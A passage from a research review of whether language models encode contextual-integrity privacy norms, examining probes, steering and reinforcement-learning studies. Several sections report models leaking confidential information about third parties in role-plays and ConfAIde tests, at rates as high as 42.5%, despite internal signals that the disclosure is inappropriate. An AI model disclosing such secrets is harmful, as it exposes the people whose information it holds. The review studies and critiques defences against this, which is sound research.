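Qwen identified the parts of the information flow more accurately than Llama but reached the right verdict less often under both laws. Mistral identified the parts about as well as Llama in the health cases but got far fewer verdicts right. The two abilities are still related, because the models judged more accurately when Li and colleagues put the correct parts into the prompt, and more accurately still when they added the relevant law. Some wrong verdicts evidently came from misreading the flow, and others from not knowing or not applying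 the rule.

The same models did much better under the GDPR, with 72% to 89% of verdicts correct. This may be partly because a model could get many verdicts right by recognising the kind of document a flow came from. The prohibited flows came from real enforcement cases, while the permitted ones came from company privacy policies and invented examples.

### The "privacy awareness gap"

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the models act on what they encode. They wrote 200 role-plays, half of which call for keeping a secret and half for legitimate sharing. In one, Alex has told Cameron in confidence about an eating disorder, and a colleague asks over lunch whether Alex is all right. The model answers as Cameron, and GPT-4o-mini judges the reply. Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of the role-plays. The researchers call the contrast between this result and the probe's near-perfect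 scores a "privacy awareness gap".

The 42.5% disclosure rate is hard to interpret. It amounts to 85 disclosures in 200 role-plays, only 100 of which called for secrecy. If all 85 disclosures were in that half, Llama revealed information in 85% of the role-plays where it should have kept it secret. If the judge also counted some legitimate sharing, the rate of improper disclosure is lower. In the published judging prompt, the researchers tell the judge that the assistant should not reveal the information, which would be the wrong standard for the half where sharing was legitimate.

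The results on Tier 3 of ConfAIde are clearer, because all 270 cases involve a secret.

| Model | Leaked the secret | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.1% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.7% | 30.4% |

All four models leak fairly often, but this doesn't establish a gap between what they represent and what they do, because the probe and the role-plays cover different cases. The probe scored 1.0 on template sentences with blatant violations. In the role-play, Cameron's colleague is worried about Alex, which makes the right answer less obvious, and nobody asks the model to judge anything. The model may have represented the disclosure as a violation and leaked anyway, represented it as acceptable, or represented neither. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to apply the probe to the hidden states from the role-plays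 in which the model leaked.

The comparison by Shao and colleagues is better on this point because their models judged the same information flows in which they later leaked data. But the models gave those judgements in answer to a separate question. An internal judgement present while the model writes the leaking message would be stronger evidence than either comparison.

*PrivGate*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that several models linearly encode "privacy sensitivity" even while they produce replies that violate privacy, and that a detector based on this signal also identifies risky cases in PrivacyLens. This is an independent sign that models represent something related to privacy even as they leak information. But the paper's lay summary describes the signal as a warning that a request involves sensitive information, which the surface hypothesis also predicts. To be evidence that models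 encode norms, the signal would have to stay low when sensitive information is shared appropriately, such as when a doctor sends a diagnosis to a specialist.

### Newer probes

In *Steering Representations, Safeguarding Privacy*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues had GPT-4o write and label 4,789 short texts based on Solove's taxonomy of privacy harms. All the texts concern privacy, but only some describe a violation. A linear probe could separate the two classes in a range of models, most accurately in the middle and later layers. The study as a whole covered 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

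They describe feeding in the texts alone, without a question about privacy. If so, the signal does not depend on asking for a verdict. This partly answers one objection to the matched pairs, which control the type of information but do ask for a verdict. However, these texts are not matched. A typical violation is a hospital employee who leaks a patient's condition on social media, and a typical harmless text is about parents using a baby monitor, so a probe could separate many of the texts by words like "leaking". *NeuroFilter* (2026) also reports probes for privacy-violating requests, including on larger models.

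The work that comes nearest to testing for an interaction is by Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*. An assistant has 26 pieces of information about an invented user, such as a phone number and medications, and a question asks for one of them during a task. The assistant should answer only if the task requires that piece of information and the user's own privacy policy allows it. When a task requires both a phone number and a list of medications, two of the policies give this pattern:

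| | Policy that allows contact details | Policy that allows health details |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | share | refuse |
| Medications | refuse | share |

Adding a score for the information to a score for the policy cannot produce this table. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The probes predicted whether the model should answer, refuse because of the policy, or refuse because the task did not require the information. The researchers then took a vote among the predictions from the most accurate heads and used the result to decide how to adjust the model's activations.

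They usually trained separate probes for each policy. Such a probe can succeed just by identifying which piece of information the question asks for, because under a fixed policy the permission depends only on that. In one test, however, they trained one set of probes on examples from all four policies. Under the strictest policy, Qwen2.5-3B with the policy in its prompt wrongly refused 67% of legitimate requests and wrongly answered 24% of the others. When the shared probes directed the adjustment, these errors fell to about 5% and 1%. The probes' vote must have been right nearly every time, including on the prompts that the unadjusted model so often got wrong. On this policy at least, the result is better evidence of a gap between representation and behaviour than the role-plays provide. Under the other three policies, the adjusted model still wrongly refused 20% to 24% of legitimate requests.

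However, the heads may encode something simpler than a norm. The prompt lists which pieces of information are accessible and which are denied, and instructs the model to check the lists. A head that finds "phone number" in the accessible list has combined a type of information with the terms for sharing it, but only by looking up a word. This shows that the model can apply a rule it has just read, but not that it applies any privacy norm of its own. The experiment also doesn't test whether changing the recipient would change the answer.

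Kim and colleagues also tested random policies, which allowed 4, 8 or 16 arbitrary pieces of information. Their method still reduced errors, so it does not rely on sensible groupings such as "health". But if they trained new probes for each random policy, as they did in their main experiments, the probes could have memorised which items that policy allowed. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks expose this problem. Training one set of probes on many random policies and testing it on new ones would rule out such memorisation.

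### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether a model combines recipient and information type under a norm that the prompt does not state. A researcher could test this with six types of information and six recipients, chosen so that each type may go to exactly three recipients and each recipient may receive exactly three types. That gives 36 pairs, half of them appropriate. The researcher would hold out 12 pairs, chosen so that each type and each recipient appears in one appropriate and one inappropriate held-out pair.

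The probe then trains on the other 24 pairs, in which every type and every recipient appears in two appropriate flows and two inappropriate ones. Adding separate scores for the type and the recipient cannot distinguish appropriate flows from inappropriate ones, because the sum that best fits the training pairs is the same for all of them. Only a signal for whether a particular recipient may have a particular type of information could generalize to the 12 held-out pairs.

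The experiment would also need varied wordings, a baseline that only counts words, and hidden states recorded before the model is asked anything about privacy. Researchers could then use the same 36 pairs in role-plays and run the probe while the model writes its reply. If the probe flagged a flow as inappropriate while the model was disclosing the information, that would be the gap Wang and colleagues describe.

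If the linear probe fails but the model answers correctly when asked directly about the 36 pairs, this would suggest that the model works out the verdict only when a question requires one, or that it stores the verdict in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

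## Is there one internal signal for privacy violations or a different one for each setting?

If a model does compute whether an information flow violates privacy norms, it could use a single direction in every setting, along which gossip about a patient and gossip about a salary both score high. It could also use a different direction for each setting, such as one for hospitals and another for offices. Contextual integrity is compatible with both, because norms differ between contexts but breaking them is a violation in every context. A less interesting possibility is that the model only detects types of data, and a probe picks out whichever types the researcher has labelled as forbidden.

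The most direct evidence comes from *NeuroFilter*, which Saswat Das and Ferdinando Fioretto published in January 2026 and revised in October. They want to stop improper requests before an assistant answers them, but they also compare the directions that their probes find in different settings.

### Two settings, two directions

In the insurance scenario, an assistant works for a hospital, has a patient's file and talks to an insurance agent about a claim. Its instructions allow it to disclose only the patient's name, age, gender, policy details, current conditions, latest hospital visit and billing details. In the scheduling scenario, the assistant has someone's calendar and arranges a job interview. It may tell the interviewer which slots are free, but nothing about the others.

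Das and Fioretto prepared ten requests for each of the four forbidden items in the insurance scenario and each of the ten in the scheduling scenario. They added an equal number of acceptable requests in a similar style and paired every request with 200 invented people. They then used linear probes to tell forbidden requests from acceptable ones. In the insurance scenario, the probes were at or close to 100% accurate in all but the first few layers of GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the scheduling scenario, they reached 100% in several layers of each model.

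A probe for general harm, trained on 2,000 malicious and 2,000 harmless prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection, did much worse on the insurance requests. Its accuracy never exceeded 65% in any layer of GPT-OSS 20B and was close to chance in several. The probe gave forbidden and acceptable requests almost the same scores, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the low accuracy. Llama Guard 4, a separate model that screens messages for many kinds of harm, flagged every forbidden request but also about 76% of the acceptable ones, even when given the list of permitted items.

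So the privacy probe is probably not detecting malicious requests in general, which is an obvious rival explanation for any "privacy" direction. This doesn't favour norms over types of data, though, because a detector for family medical history would have no more in common with a harm detector than a detector for privacy norms would.

Das and Fioretto then compared the insurance direction with the scheduling direction in Qwen 2.5 32B. The two directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0. Das and Fioretto conclude that privacy violations have no universal direction and that each context needs its own probe.

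### What a right angle means

Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, as *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out. Qwen's hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014. Suppose the insurance and scheduling directions have equal length and share a component c, with everything else in them unrelated:

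w₁ = c + u₁ and w₂ = c + u₂, so cosine = |c|² / |w₁|²

If c made up only a tenth of the squared length, the cosine would be 0.1, about seven standard deviations above zero. By this measure, the two probes share almost nothing.

But a probe's weights don't show everything the hidden states contain. Logistic regression gives the most weight to whatever best separates its training examples. If the two settings shared a weak violation signal and each also had a strong cue of its own, the weights would mostly reflect the cues. The wording around the requests also matters, because the two scenarios come with different instructions and a change of framing alone was enough to change Noël's directions. Further training of the same model can change a direction too. When Das and Fioretto trained insurance probes on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to the instruction-tuned version, some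 later layers still gave high accuracy but most did worse.

Truthfulness researchers have met the same difficulty. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict from hidden states whether a model's answer was correct. Classifiers trained on different tasks pointed in largely different directions and, consistent with this, failed on one another's tasks. When the researchers made each classifier rely on only a few of the numbers in the hidden state, classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different numbers.

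A direction found in one setting can work in another even when the directions for the two settings are poorly aligned. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers to general science questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. Across five models, no two of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31. Using the science direction to choose among answers to the misconception questions still raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points in Gemma, 8.6 in Llama and 4.8 in Qwen. In the experiments on chain-of-thought faithfulness, a steering vector from one set of questions aligned with none of the vectors from the other sets, but it changed the model's behaviour on one of those sets.

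Running the insurance probe on the scheduling requests would settle this for privacy, but Das and Fioretto report no such test. If the probe did well, the right angle would be misleading. If it scored about 50%, the case for separate signals would be much stronger.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes truth probes for simple factual tasks that point in different directions in early layers and become more alike in late ones. The early directions may reflect surface features, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. If the model formed a general privacy verdict, the directions for different settings might converge in the same way once it had identified what each request involves. The insurance and scheduling directions instead stay perpendicular in every layer. This is modest evidence against a general verdict, at least while the model reads a request, although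 the truth probes also converged less on tasks that took several steps of reasoning.

### Adding up detectors for forbidden items

Another of Das and Fioretto's experiments bears more directly on the choice between norms and types of data. For each forbidden item in the insurance scenario, they trained a probe to tell requests for that item from general prompts that don't mention it. Each of these probes detects a topic, and its training labels contain nothing about whether the request is allowed. They then combined the probes into a weighted sum. With four forbidden items, the combined score is

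V = λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + λ₃z₃ + λ₄z₄

where zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ is the score of the detector for item k, and λₖ is its weight. If someone asks for the patient's family medical history, the detector for that item gives a high score, the other three give low ones, and the sum is high. If someone asks for the policy number, all four scores are low, and so is the sum.

In Qwen 2.5 32B, this sum, Σ λₖwₖ, separated forbidden requests from acceptable ones with over 93.5% accuracy in most of the later layers, and accuracy peaked at 98.18% in layer 47 of 65. The sum lies in a four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space. Those four dimensions were chosen to detect topics, yet using them alone works almost as well as the full violation probe. Das and Fioretto suggest that violation directions "arise largely from a combination of directions pertaining to sensitive attributes."

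That sum is a version of f(t), the function that defines the surface hypothesis, and it does not depend on the recipient, the sender or the terms of the disclosure. It falls a few points short of a perfect score. The gap might come from something more norm-like, or just from items that resemble each other, such as past conditions (forbidden) and current ones (allowed).

The result also suggests that the right angle may have another explanation. The forbidden items in the insurance scenario come from a medical file, and those in the scheduling scenario come from a calendar. Two sums of detectors for different items would be close to perpendicular even if the model took no account of context. A control would be to compare directions within one scenario, such as the detectors for family medical history and another forbidden item in the same file. If these are also perpendicular, the right angle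 between insurance and scheduling is not evidence of context-specific norms.

A sparse autoencoder offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Das and Fioretto trained one on Qwen 2.5 7B and built a violation direction by weighting each feature by how much more active it was on forbidden requests than on acceptable ones. In the best layer, the direction was 99.58% accurate. The training text was TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, so the autoencoder seems unlikely to have learned a feature for improper disclosure to an insurer. The direction could be accurate without such a feature, because the autoencoder had four times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, and a weighted sum of that many features can approximate almost any direction. Examining what the most heavily weighted features respond to would be more informative than the accuracy.

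### Why the data cannot decide

The success of the topic detectors doesn't refute the norm hypothesis. Within the insurance scenario the sender is always the hospital's assistant, the recipient is always an insurance agent, and the purpose is always to evaluate a claim. If those values are s₀, r₀ and p₀, and the subject is the patient q₀, then

g(s₀, r₀, q₀, t, p₀) = f₀(t)

When requests differ only in information type, whether they violate a norm depends only on that type. A model that fully understood insurance norms would therefore give the same answers to all 80 requests as one that only recognised family medical history. The topic detectors show that the probe's accuracy can be explained without a norm, but they don't show that the model has none.

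The probes also reached 100% in the experiment with PrivacyLens, where the 493 stories cover many senders, recipients and kinds of information, and the assistant had no privacy instructions. But they could have reached this score from the requests alone, without using the stories or any detail of the information flow. Das and Fioretto had a language model write 100 malicious requests and 100 acceptable ones, and paired each with every story, for 98,600 combinations. A given request therefore has the same label in every story.

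The accuracy figures are also less impressive because requests repeat. No pair of request and person appears in both training and test data, but the same request can appear in both with different people. If the researchers split the insurance pairs at random, the probe trained on each of the 80 requests with about 140 of the 200 patients. A linear probe with 5,120 weights could probably learn an arbitrary label for each of 80 requests, and would then score close to 100% on the test. Training the probe on random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, would show how much of the accuracy comes from memorizing a label for each request. So would holding out whole requests, or all requests for one forbidden item. A probe that detects a norm should still work on an item absent from the training data, whereas a topic detector should fail.

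Das and Fioretto acknowledge part of this limitation, writing that their probes rely on the norms defined in training and aren't designed to detect other violations. The company that deploys the assistant must therefore specify what is forbidden. That is acceptable in a filter, but it means the context-dependence they report may exist only in the labels.

### A signal that carries over

*PrivGate*, by contrast, seems to support a single signal. It describes a "privacy manifold", apparently a region of the hidden states in which privacy sensitivity varies along straight lines, and reports that the signal generalises to PrivacyLens, whose cases differ from the ones used to find it. The system has the model reason explicitly before replying only when the signal is high. This cut leakage by 62.6% on average and used 15.9% more tokens.

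Whether this is a general norm signal depends on what "sensitivity" means. Every case in PrivacyLens is a violation, so the acceptable cases in any test of risk detection must come from elsewhere. If they are everyday requests with nothing delicate in them, a detector for the topics of health, money and relationships would pass the test. The lay summary's contrast with "ordinary low-risk requests" is consistent with that possibility. The paper's title, however, refers to contextual integrity. *Position* warns that research on language models often applies that theory without its fundamental tenets, and treating appropriateness as a degree of sensitivity would be an example of this.

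The drop in leakage doesn't settle the question either. The signal is used only to trigger more reasoning. A false alarm uses some extra tokens, but the model can still conclude that sharing is fine, so a crude detector of sensitive topics might work nearly as well as a detector of norm violations.

The case of John's job search would distinguish a sensitivity signal from a norm signal. Shao and colleagues note that the assistant could acceptably mention the search to John's manager if it came from the transcript of a meeting the manager had attended, and not from John's calendar. The fact, the subject and the recipient are the same in both versions, so a sensitivity signal should be high in both, but a norm signal should fall when the source is the transcript.

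A general sensitivity signal would also make PrivGate compatible with NeuroFilter. Suppose hidden states contain a direction σ for sensitivity, plus separate directions for particular topics. The average difference between forbidden and acceptable requests is then

Δ = (S₁ − S₀)σ + (difference in topics)

where S₁ and S₀ are the average sensitivity of the forbidden and acceptable requests. In the insurance scenario even the acceptable requests ask for personal and medical details, so S₁ and S₀ may be close, and the probe would have little reason to use σ. Compare a request for someone's diagnosis with a request for a recipe, and σ would dominate. One study could then find a signal that carries over and the other could find perpendicular directions, in the same model, without a norm anywhere.

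### One norm, many norms or none

Experiments that pool examples from many settings don't establish that a model has a single norm signal. Zhang and colleagues used their dataset based on Solove's taxonomy to steer models towards protecting privacy. They report that the method works in 12 models and that the privacy-enhanced representations transfer between language models and vision-language models from the same source. This transfer is between models, so it doesn't show that one signal works across settings. Even a single direction that works in many settings may be a sum of local ones. Suppose w = w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is a hospital direction and w₂ an office direction. A hospital text with representation h then scores w₁ · h + w₂ · h, and if w₂ · h hardly varies among hospital texts, w works about as well there as w₁ alone. To show a common signal, a researcher would have to leave one category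 of harm out of training and test on it.

The better evidence for a general signal comes from Wang and colleagues, who found transfer from their own templates to ConfAIde, although one principal component was not enough to capture the signal. Data-type detectors can't explain their results on matched pairs, but they prompted the model for a verdict, and a model that is about to give one may use the same direction whatever the subject. NeuroFilter does not prompt for a verdict. Perhaps models have a general signal when they judge and mostly topic detectors when they read a request, but no experiment has compared the two conditions in the same model with the same information flows.

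Topic detectors are the simplest explanation for the results on NeuroFilter's requests. It is still unclear whether models represent one general norm or many local ones, because none of these experiments keeps the information the same and changes the recipient without also asking the model for a verdict.

Das and Fioretto's materials could be adapted to do this. Keep the patient files, and replace the insurance agent with a specialist in hereditary disease. The specialist should have the family medical history, which the agent should not, and has no use for the policy number or the billing codes, which the agent needs. Every verdict on these items reverses. The researcher trains a probe only on requests to share information with the insurance agent, leaves the list of permitted items out of the instructions so that the model can't look up the answer, and then tests the probe in three ways:

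| Test of the insurance probe | One general norm signal | Separate signal for each setting | Data-type detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent, but the patient has authorised release of the family history | score falls | score falls | score stays the same |
| Same items, but the specialist asks for them | close to 100% correct | about 50% correct | close to 0% correct |
| Requests from the scheduling scenario | close to 100% correct | about 50% correct | about 50% correct |

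The specialist's requests are the most informative, because a detector of data types would get nearly all of them wrong. Adding a score for the recipient wouldn't help the detector, since it would leave the order of those requests unchanged. Local norms and topic detectors both predict failure on the scheduling requests, so the patient's authorisation is needed to tell them apart. A score of 50% on the scheduling requests could also have an incidental cause, such as a difference in the length or layout of the prompts, so the test would need several new settings and several wordings in each.

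## Does steering or training show that models use a privacy norm?

Probes cannot show that a model uses a signal, so researchers have turned to interventions. Several groups have reduced leakage by changing a model's hidden states, and others by training the model. But leakage could also fall because the model became more cautious in general, or because the intervention damaged its ability to write a sensible reply.

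Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example of a convincing intervention. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. On two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, which could not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards one answer.

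A steering vector can produce the right behaviour without recreating anything the model normally uses. Shih and colleagues tested vectors that made models perform simple word tasks, such as translating English into Spanish. These vectors were 77 times as large as the natural change in hidden states in a Qwen model, and 26 times as large in a Llama model. At the natural size, they had almost no effect.

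For privacy, the equivalent of the first experiment would be replacing an encoded doctor with payroll, as described earlier. The steering experiments on privacy so far resemble the second kind.

### Steering along three parameters

Wang and colleagues had found separate directions for the information type, the recipient and the transmission principle. They steered the same four models by adding all three directions at five layers:

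h′ = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)

Each v has length 1, and α sets the strength. For comparison, they also steered with the single direction that their probe used to separate appropriate flows from inappropriate ones. They pushed the hidden states towards the inappropriate side, presumably because a model that represents a flow as a violation should withhold the information.

On their own 200 role-plays, with Llama-3.1-8B and α = 1, the single direction cut leakage from 42.5% to 21.5%, and the three directions cut it to 0.5%. (One table gives 5.0%, but the reported reduction of 98.8% and the later tables fit only 0.5%.) They then applied the same directions to the 270 secrets in Tier 3 of ConfAIde, without adjusting them:

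| Model | No steering | One direction, α = 0.5 | Three directions, α = 0.5 | One direction, α = 1 | Three directions, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.1% | 47.4% | 2.6% | 21.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.5% | 39.6% | 33.0% | 39.3% | 15.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 54.6% | 1.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.7% | 58.5% | 27.4% | 76.7% | 43.3% |

The single direction is the only one of these that Wang and colleagues derived from appropriateness, so it is the most direct test of whether the models act on a privacy verdict. If they did, steering them towards "inappropriate" should have reduced leakage. At α = 0.5 it increased leakage in all four models, and by a lot in three of them, so the direction did not work as a privacy verdict here, even though a probe reads it as one. One possible reason is that the inappropriate examples are full of gossip, such as the doctor's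 conversation at the dinner party, and steering towards them made the models more likely to gossip.

The three directions did much better, except in Llama-2, where leakage rose from 23.7% to 43.3% at the higher strength. They also reduced leakage in legal cases from PrivaCI-Bench. In Llama-3.1, it fell from 18.0% to 15.3% at α = 0.5 and to zero at α = 1.

### What the steering did to other answers

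Wang and colleagues also gave the steered Llama-3.1 200 ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with privacy. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5:

| Steering | Helpfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58 | 4.76 | 4.89 |
| One direction, α = 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.61 | 4.62 |
| Three directions, α = 0.5 | 1.04 | 2.53 | 1.51 |
| One direction, α = 1 | 1.07 | 2.40 | 1.28 |
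| Three directions, α = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 2.6% leakage rate on ConfAIde therefore comes from a model that could barely answer an ordinary request, and the 0.5% and 0.0% rates come from one with the lowest possible scores. Incoherent replies don't reveal secrets, so they lower the leakage rate. The researchers consider this loss of ability manageable because a developer could use a lower α, but they tested no value below 0.5.

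Damage to ordinary answers probably doesn't fully explain the drop in leaks. The single direction at α = 1 harmed ordinary answers about as much as the three directions at α = 0.5, but Llama-3.1 leaked 21.9% of the secrets with the single direction and 2.6% with the three. Steering with three random directions of the same total length would show how much of this difference depends on the directions being related to privacy.

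Half of the 200 role-plays call for disclosure, so the results on appropriate sharing should help here. The judge rated 90% of the steered replies at α = 1 as appropriate. If those ratings are right, the model shared appropriately in at least 80 of the 100 cases that call for disclosure, which is hard to believe of a model that scored 1.00 for coherence. Every disclosure counts as wrong under the judging prompt, so the judge may have rated replies as appropriate because they disclosed nothing.

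### What the three axes stand for

Each axis is the first principal component of hidden states from the examples that vary one parameter, such as who asks about Jordan's health. It is computed without labels for appropriateness. Its sign is also arbitrary, so adding it could move the model's representation towards either the journalist or the specialist. The component may also partly reflect differences among the 100 base contexts.

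Steering Llama-3.1 along each axis separately at α = 0.5 made it leak more on ConfAIde. Leakage rose from 24.1% to 58.5% with the information-type axis, 62.6% with the recipient axis and 53.3% with the transmission-principle axis. Wang and colleagues argue that the unsteered model already respects all three parameters to some extent, that steering only one upsets the balance between them, and that only the three together cover the norm.

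This would be a kind of interaction, but the comparison also changes the size of the push. Three perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length √3, so the combined push at α = 0.5 is about as long as a single-axis push at α = 0.87. Size matters, because the single probe direction doubled Llama-3.1's leakage at α = 0.5 and slightly reduced it at α = 1. On the researchers' own role-plays at α = 1, each axis alone did reduce leakage, from 42.5% to between 18.5% and 27.5%.

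Adding axes for the sender and the data subject made steering less reliable, although contextual integrity counts both as parameters. At α = 1, going from three axes to five raised leakage in the role-plays from 0.5% to 16.0% for Llama-3.1 and from 52% to 88% for Llama-2. The researchers conclude that the two extra directions carry no stable signal about norms and interfere with the others.

Interference cannot explain the results of steering along one axis at a time. Steering Llama-3.1 along the information-type axis alone reduced leakage to 23.0% in the three-parameter experiment, but raised it to 50.0% at the same strength in the five-parameter experiment. The effects of the recipient and transmission-principle axes reversed in the same way. The researchers had generated new examples for the five-parameter experiment, which may have changed the axes, their signs or the choice of layers.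 If new examples can reverse the effect of an axis, the model is unlikely to use that axis to represent recipients or information types.

### The same push for every flow

Steering with a fixed vector has a more general limitation. Suppose the model withholds information when some score w · h is high enough. After steering, the score is

w · (h + αv) = w · h + αw · v

The last term is the same for every flow, so the push can correct a threshold that is too lax but cannot change which flows score higher than others. This is only an approximation, because later layers in real models can turn the same push into different effects, but it predicts that a fixed vector will reduce proper and improper disclosures together. Subtracting an email-address direction from Gemma, as Frikha and colleagues did, shows how far leakage can fall without any norm being involved.

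*SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed vector to keep private details out of the reasoning that models write before they answer. The vector was the average hidden state in cases with a leak minus the average in cases without one, and SALT steered along it at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. The share of reasoning traces that leaked fell from 72.7% to 59.5% in QwQ-32B, from 38.5% to 31.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 7.7% to 5.3% in a small DeepSeek model. Scores for the final answers changed little, rising from 0.812 to 0.843 in QwQ and falling from 0.758 to 0.710 in Llama, so SALT seems to do much less damage than steering along three axes.

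It is also a weaker test of norms. In a standard transformer, the last layer's output is used only to choose the next token. If the edit is made there, it can directly change only the first token of the reasoning, and it affects the rest only through that token. Batra and colleagues found that the activity most associated with leaks peaked a few layers earlier. A model may also have to mention a diagnosis in its reasoning to decide to withhold it, and whether that mention violates contextual integrity depends on who can read the reasoning.

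Zhang and colleagues built a steering method on Solove's taxonomy to provide privacy protection "independent of data and tasks". That is a sensible aim for a general safeguard, but privacy norms depend on both the data and the task. The method's success across 12 models would be evidence that they use a norm, rather than general caution, only if the steered models still shared information when they should.

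Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, measured both kinds of error. They showed photographs to four vision-language models and asked where each one was taken. Human annotators had decided whether each answer should give no more than a vague region, the country or city, or the exact place. A photograph of a private home might call for only a vague region, and a photograph of a landmark for the exact place. The researchers compared a fixed vector that reduces disclosure with a method that estimates the right level of detail from the model's hidden state, then steers the model towards more detail, towards less, or not at all.

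| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | Push chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.0% / 37.0% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 16.9% / 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.6% / 9.1% | 34.7% / 15.3% | 30.7% / 10.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 40.7% / 20.6% | 24.7% / 30.9% | 28.0% / 17.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% / 40.8% | 19.2% / 42.7% | 18.8% / 27.1% |

(Answers that were too precise / answers that were too vague.)

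In every model, the fixed vector made overly precise answers less common and overly vague answers more common, as the equation predicts. Setting the steering separately for each image reduced both errors in three of the four models. The hidden states must therefore contain information about the appropriate level that the models fail to use. When Chen and colleagues asked the models directly which level was appropriate, the models averaged 44.9%, compared with 61.5% for the estimate from hidden states and 40.3% for always choosing the strictest level.

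But the norm in this system comes from outside the model. The researchers fitted the estimate to 717 human-labeled images, and that estimate may only distinguish homes from landmarks. The experiment does not account for who is asking, so it cannot show whether the models would tell a relative more than a stranger.

### Rewarding the right disclosures

Training can change how a model treats each information flow, which a fixed steering vector mostly cannot do. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-4 to generate roughly 700 tasks, such as messaging a restaurant manager to book a private event. Each task mixes information it requires (the number of guests) with information the assistant should withhold (medical history), without labeling which is which. They trained on 590 of these tasks and tested on 73.

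The model first reasons about whether each item is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to share, and then writes the message. A program searches the message for keywords and computes a reward:

R = (share of required keywords present) − (share of restricted keywords present)

A reply in the wrong format scores −1. For each task, the model writes several replies, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. A message that includes everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that withholds everything scores 0 − 0 = 0, so general caution isn't rewarded. The model can score higher only by telling the two kinds of information apart.

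| Model | No restricted information: before → after | All required information: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5% → 59.4% | 35.9% → 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% → 57.8% | 53.1% → 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8% → 89.1% | 67.3% → 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% → 79.7% | 64.3% → 79.7% |

Mistral and Llama withheld more of what they should withhold and also shared more of what they should share, so caution cannot explain their results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers varied the relative weight of sharing and withholding in the reward by a factor of 16. All five versions beat the untrained model on both measures, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular weighting.

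However, the models may have learned which information is relevant to a task rather than a privacy norm. GPT-4 labeled each type of information as either required or restricted, so the training never includes information that the task needs but the recipient isn't allowed to have. Ebead and colleagues' models did worst in such cases, for example when a fellow student asks for the bank account number that the billing office needs. A model that shares everything the task needs and nothing else would get a perfect score in Lan and colleagues' evaluation but still give the student the number.

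The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, where the records are much longer and the assistant uses tools. Qwen2.5-7B's leakage rate fell from 50.3% to 33.7%, while its helpfulness rose from 1.99 to 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 3. Counting only helpful replies, leakage fell in all four models tested, for example from 52.1% to 29.6% in Mistral. A language model judged these leaks, so the drop was not merely the result of paraphrasing keywords.

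### Counting what the model leaves out

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, object that the keyword lists come from GPT-4 and are sometimes contradictory. In one hotel booking, "250 attendees" is both required and restricted. The researchers instead collected judgements from 599 people. In each of 1,350 invented scenarios, annotators compared two messages by AI assistants and marked whether each leaked something sensitive or omitted something useful. Two annotators agreed about a leak 78% of the time.

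The researchers then trained three small models with different rewards. One reward comes from a language model that compares new replies and is given what people wrote about earlier replies to the same task. Another comes from a separate reward model trained on people's preferences and their labels for leaks, but not on their labels for omissions. The researchers also retrained the models with Lan and colleagues' reward and data.

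| Model | Untrained | Keyword reward | Reward model | Judge with human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% / 49.4% | 45.2% / 54.4% | 35.1% / 60.1% | 40.8% / 51.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% / 41.2% | 42.9% / 54.2% | 46.8% / 59.3% | 41.2% / 48.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% / 53.4% | 38.3% / 61.5% | 27.8% / 62.4% | 28.6% / 51.2% |

(Messages that leaked sensitive information / messages that omitted relevant information.)

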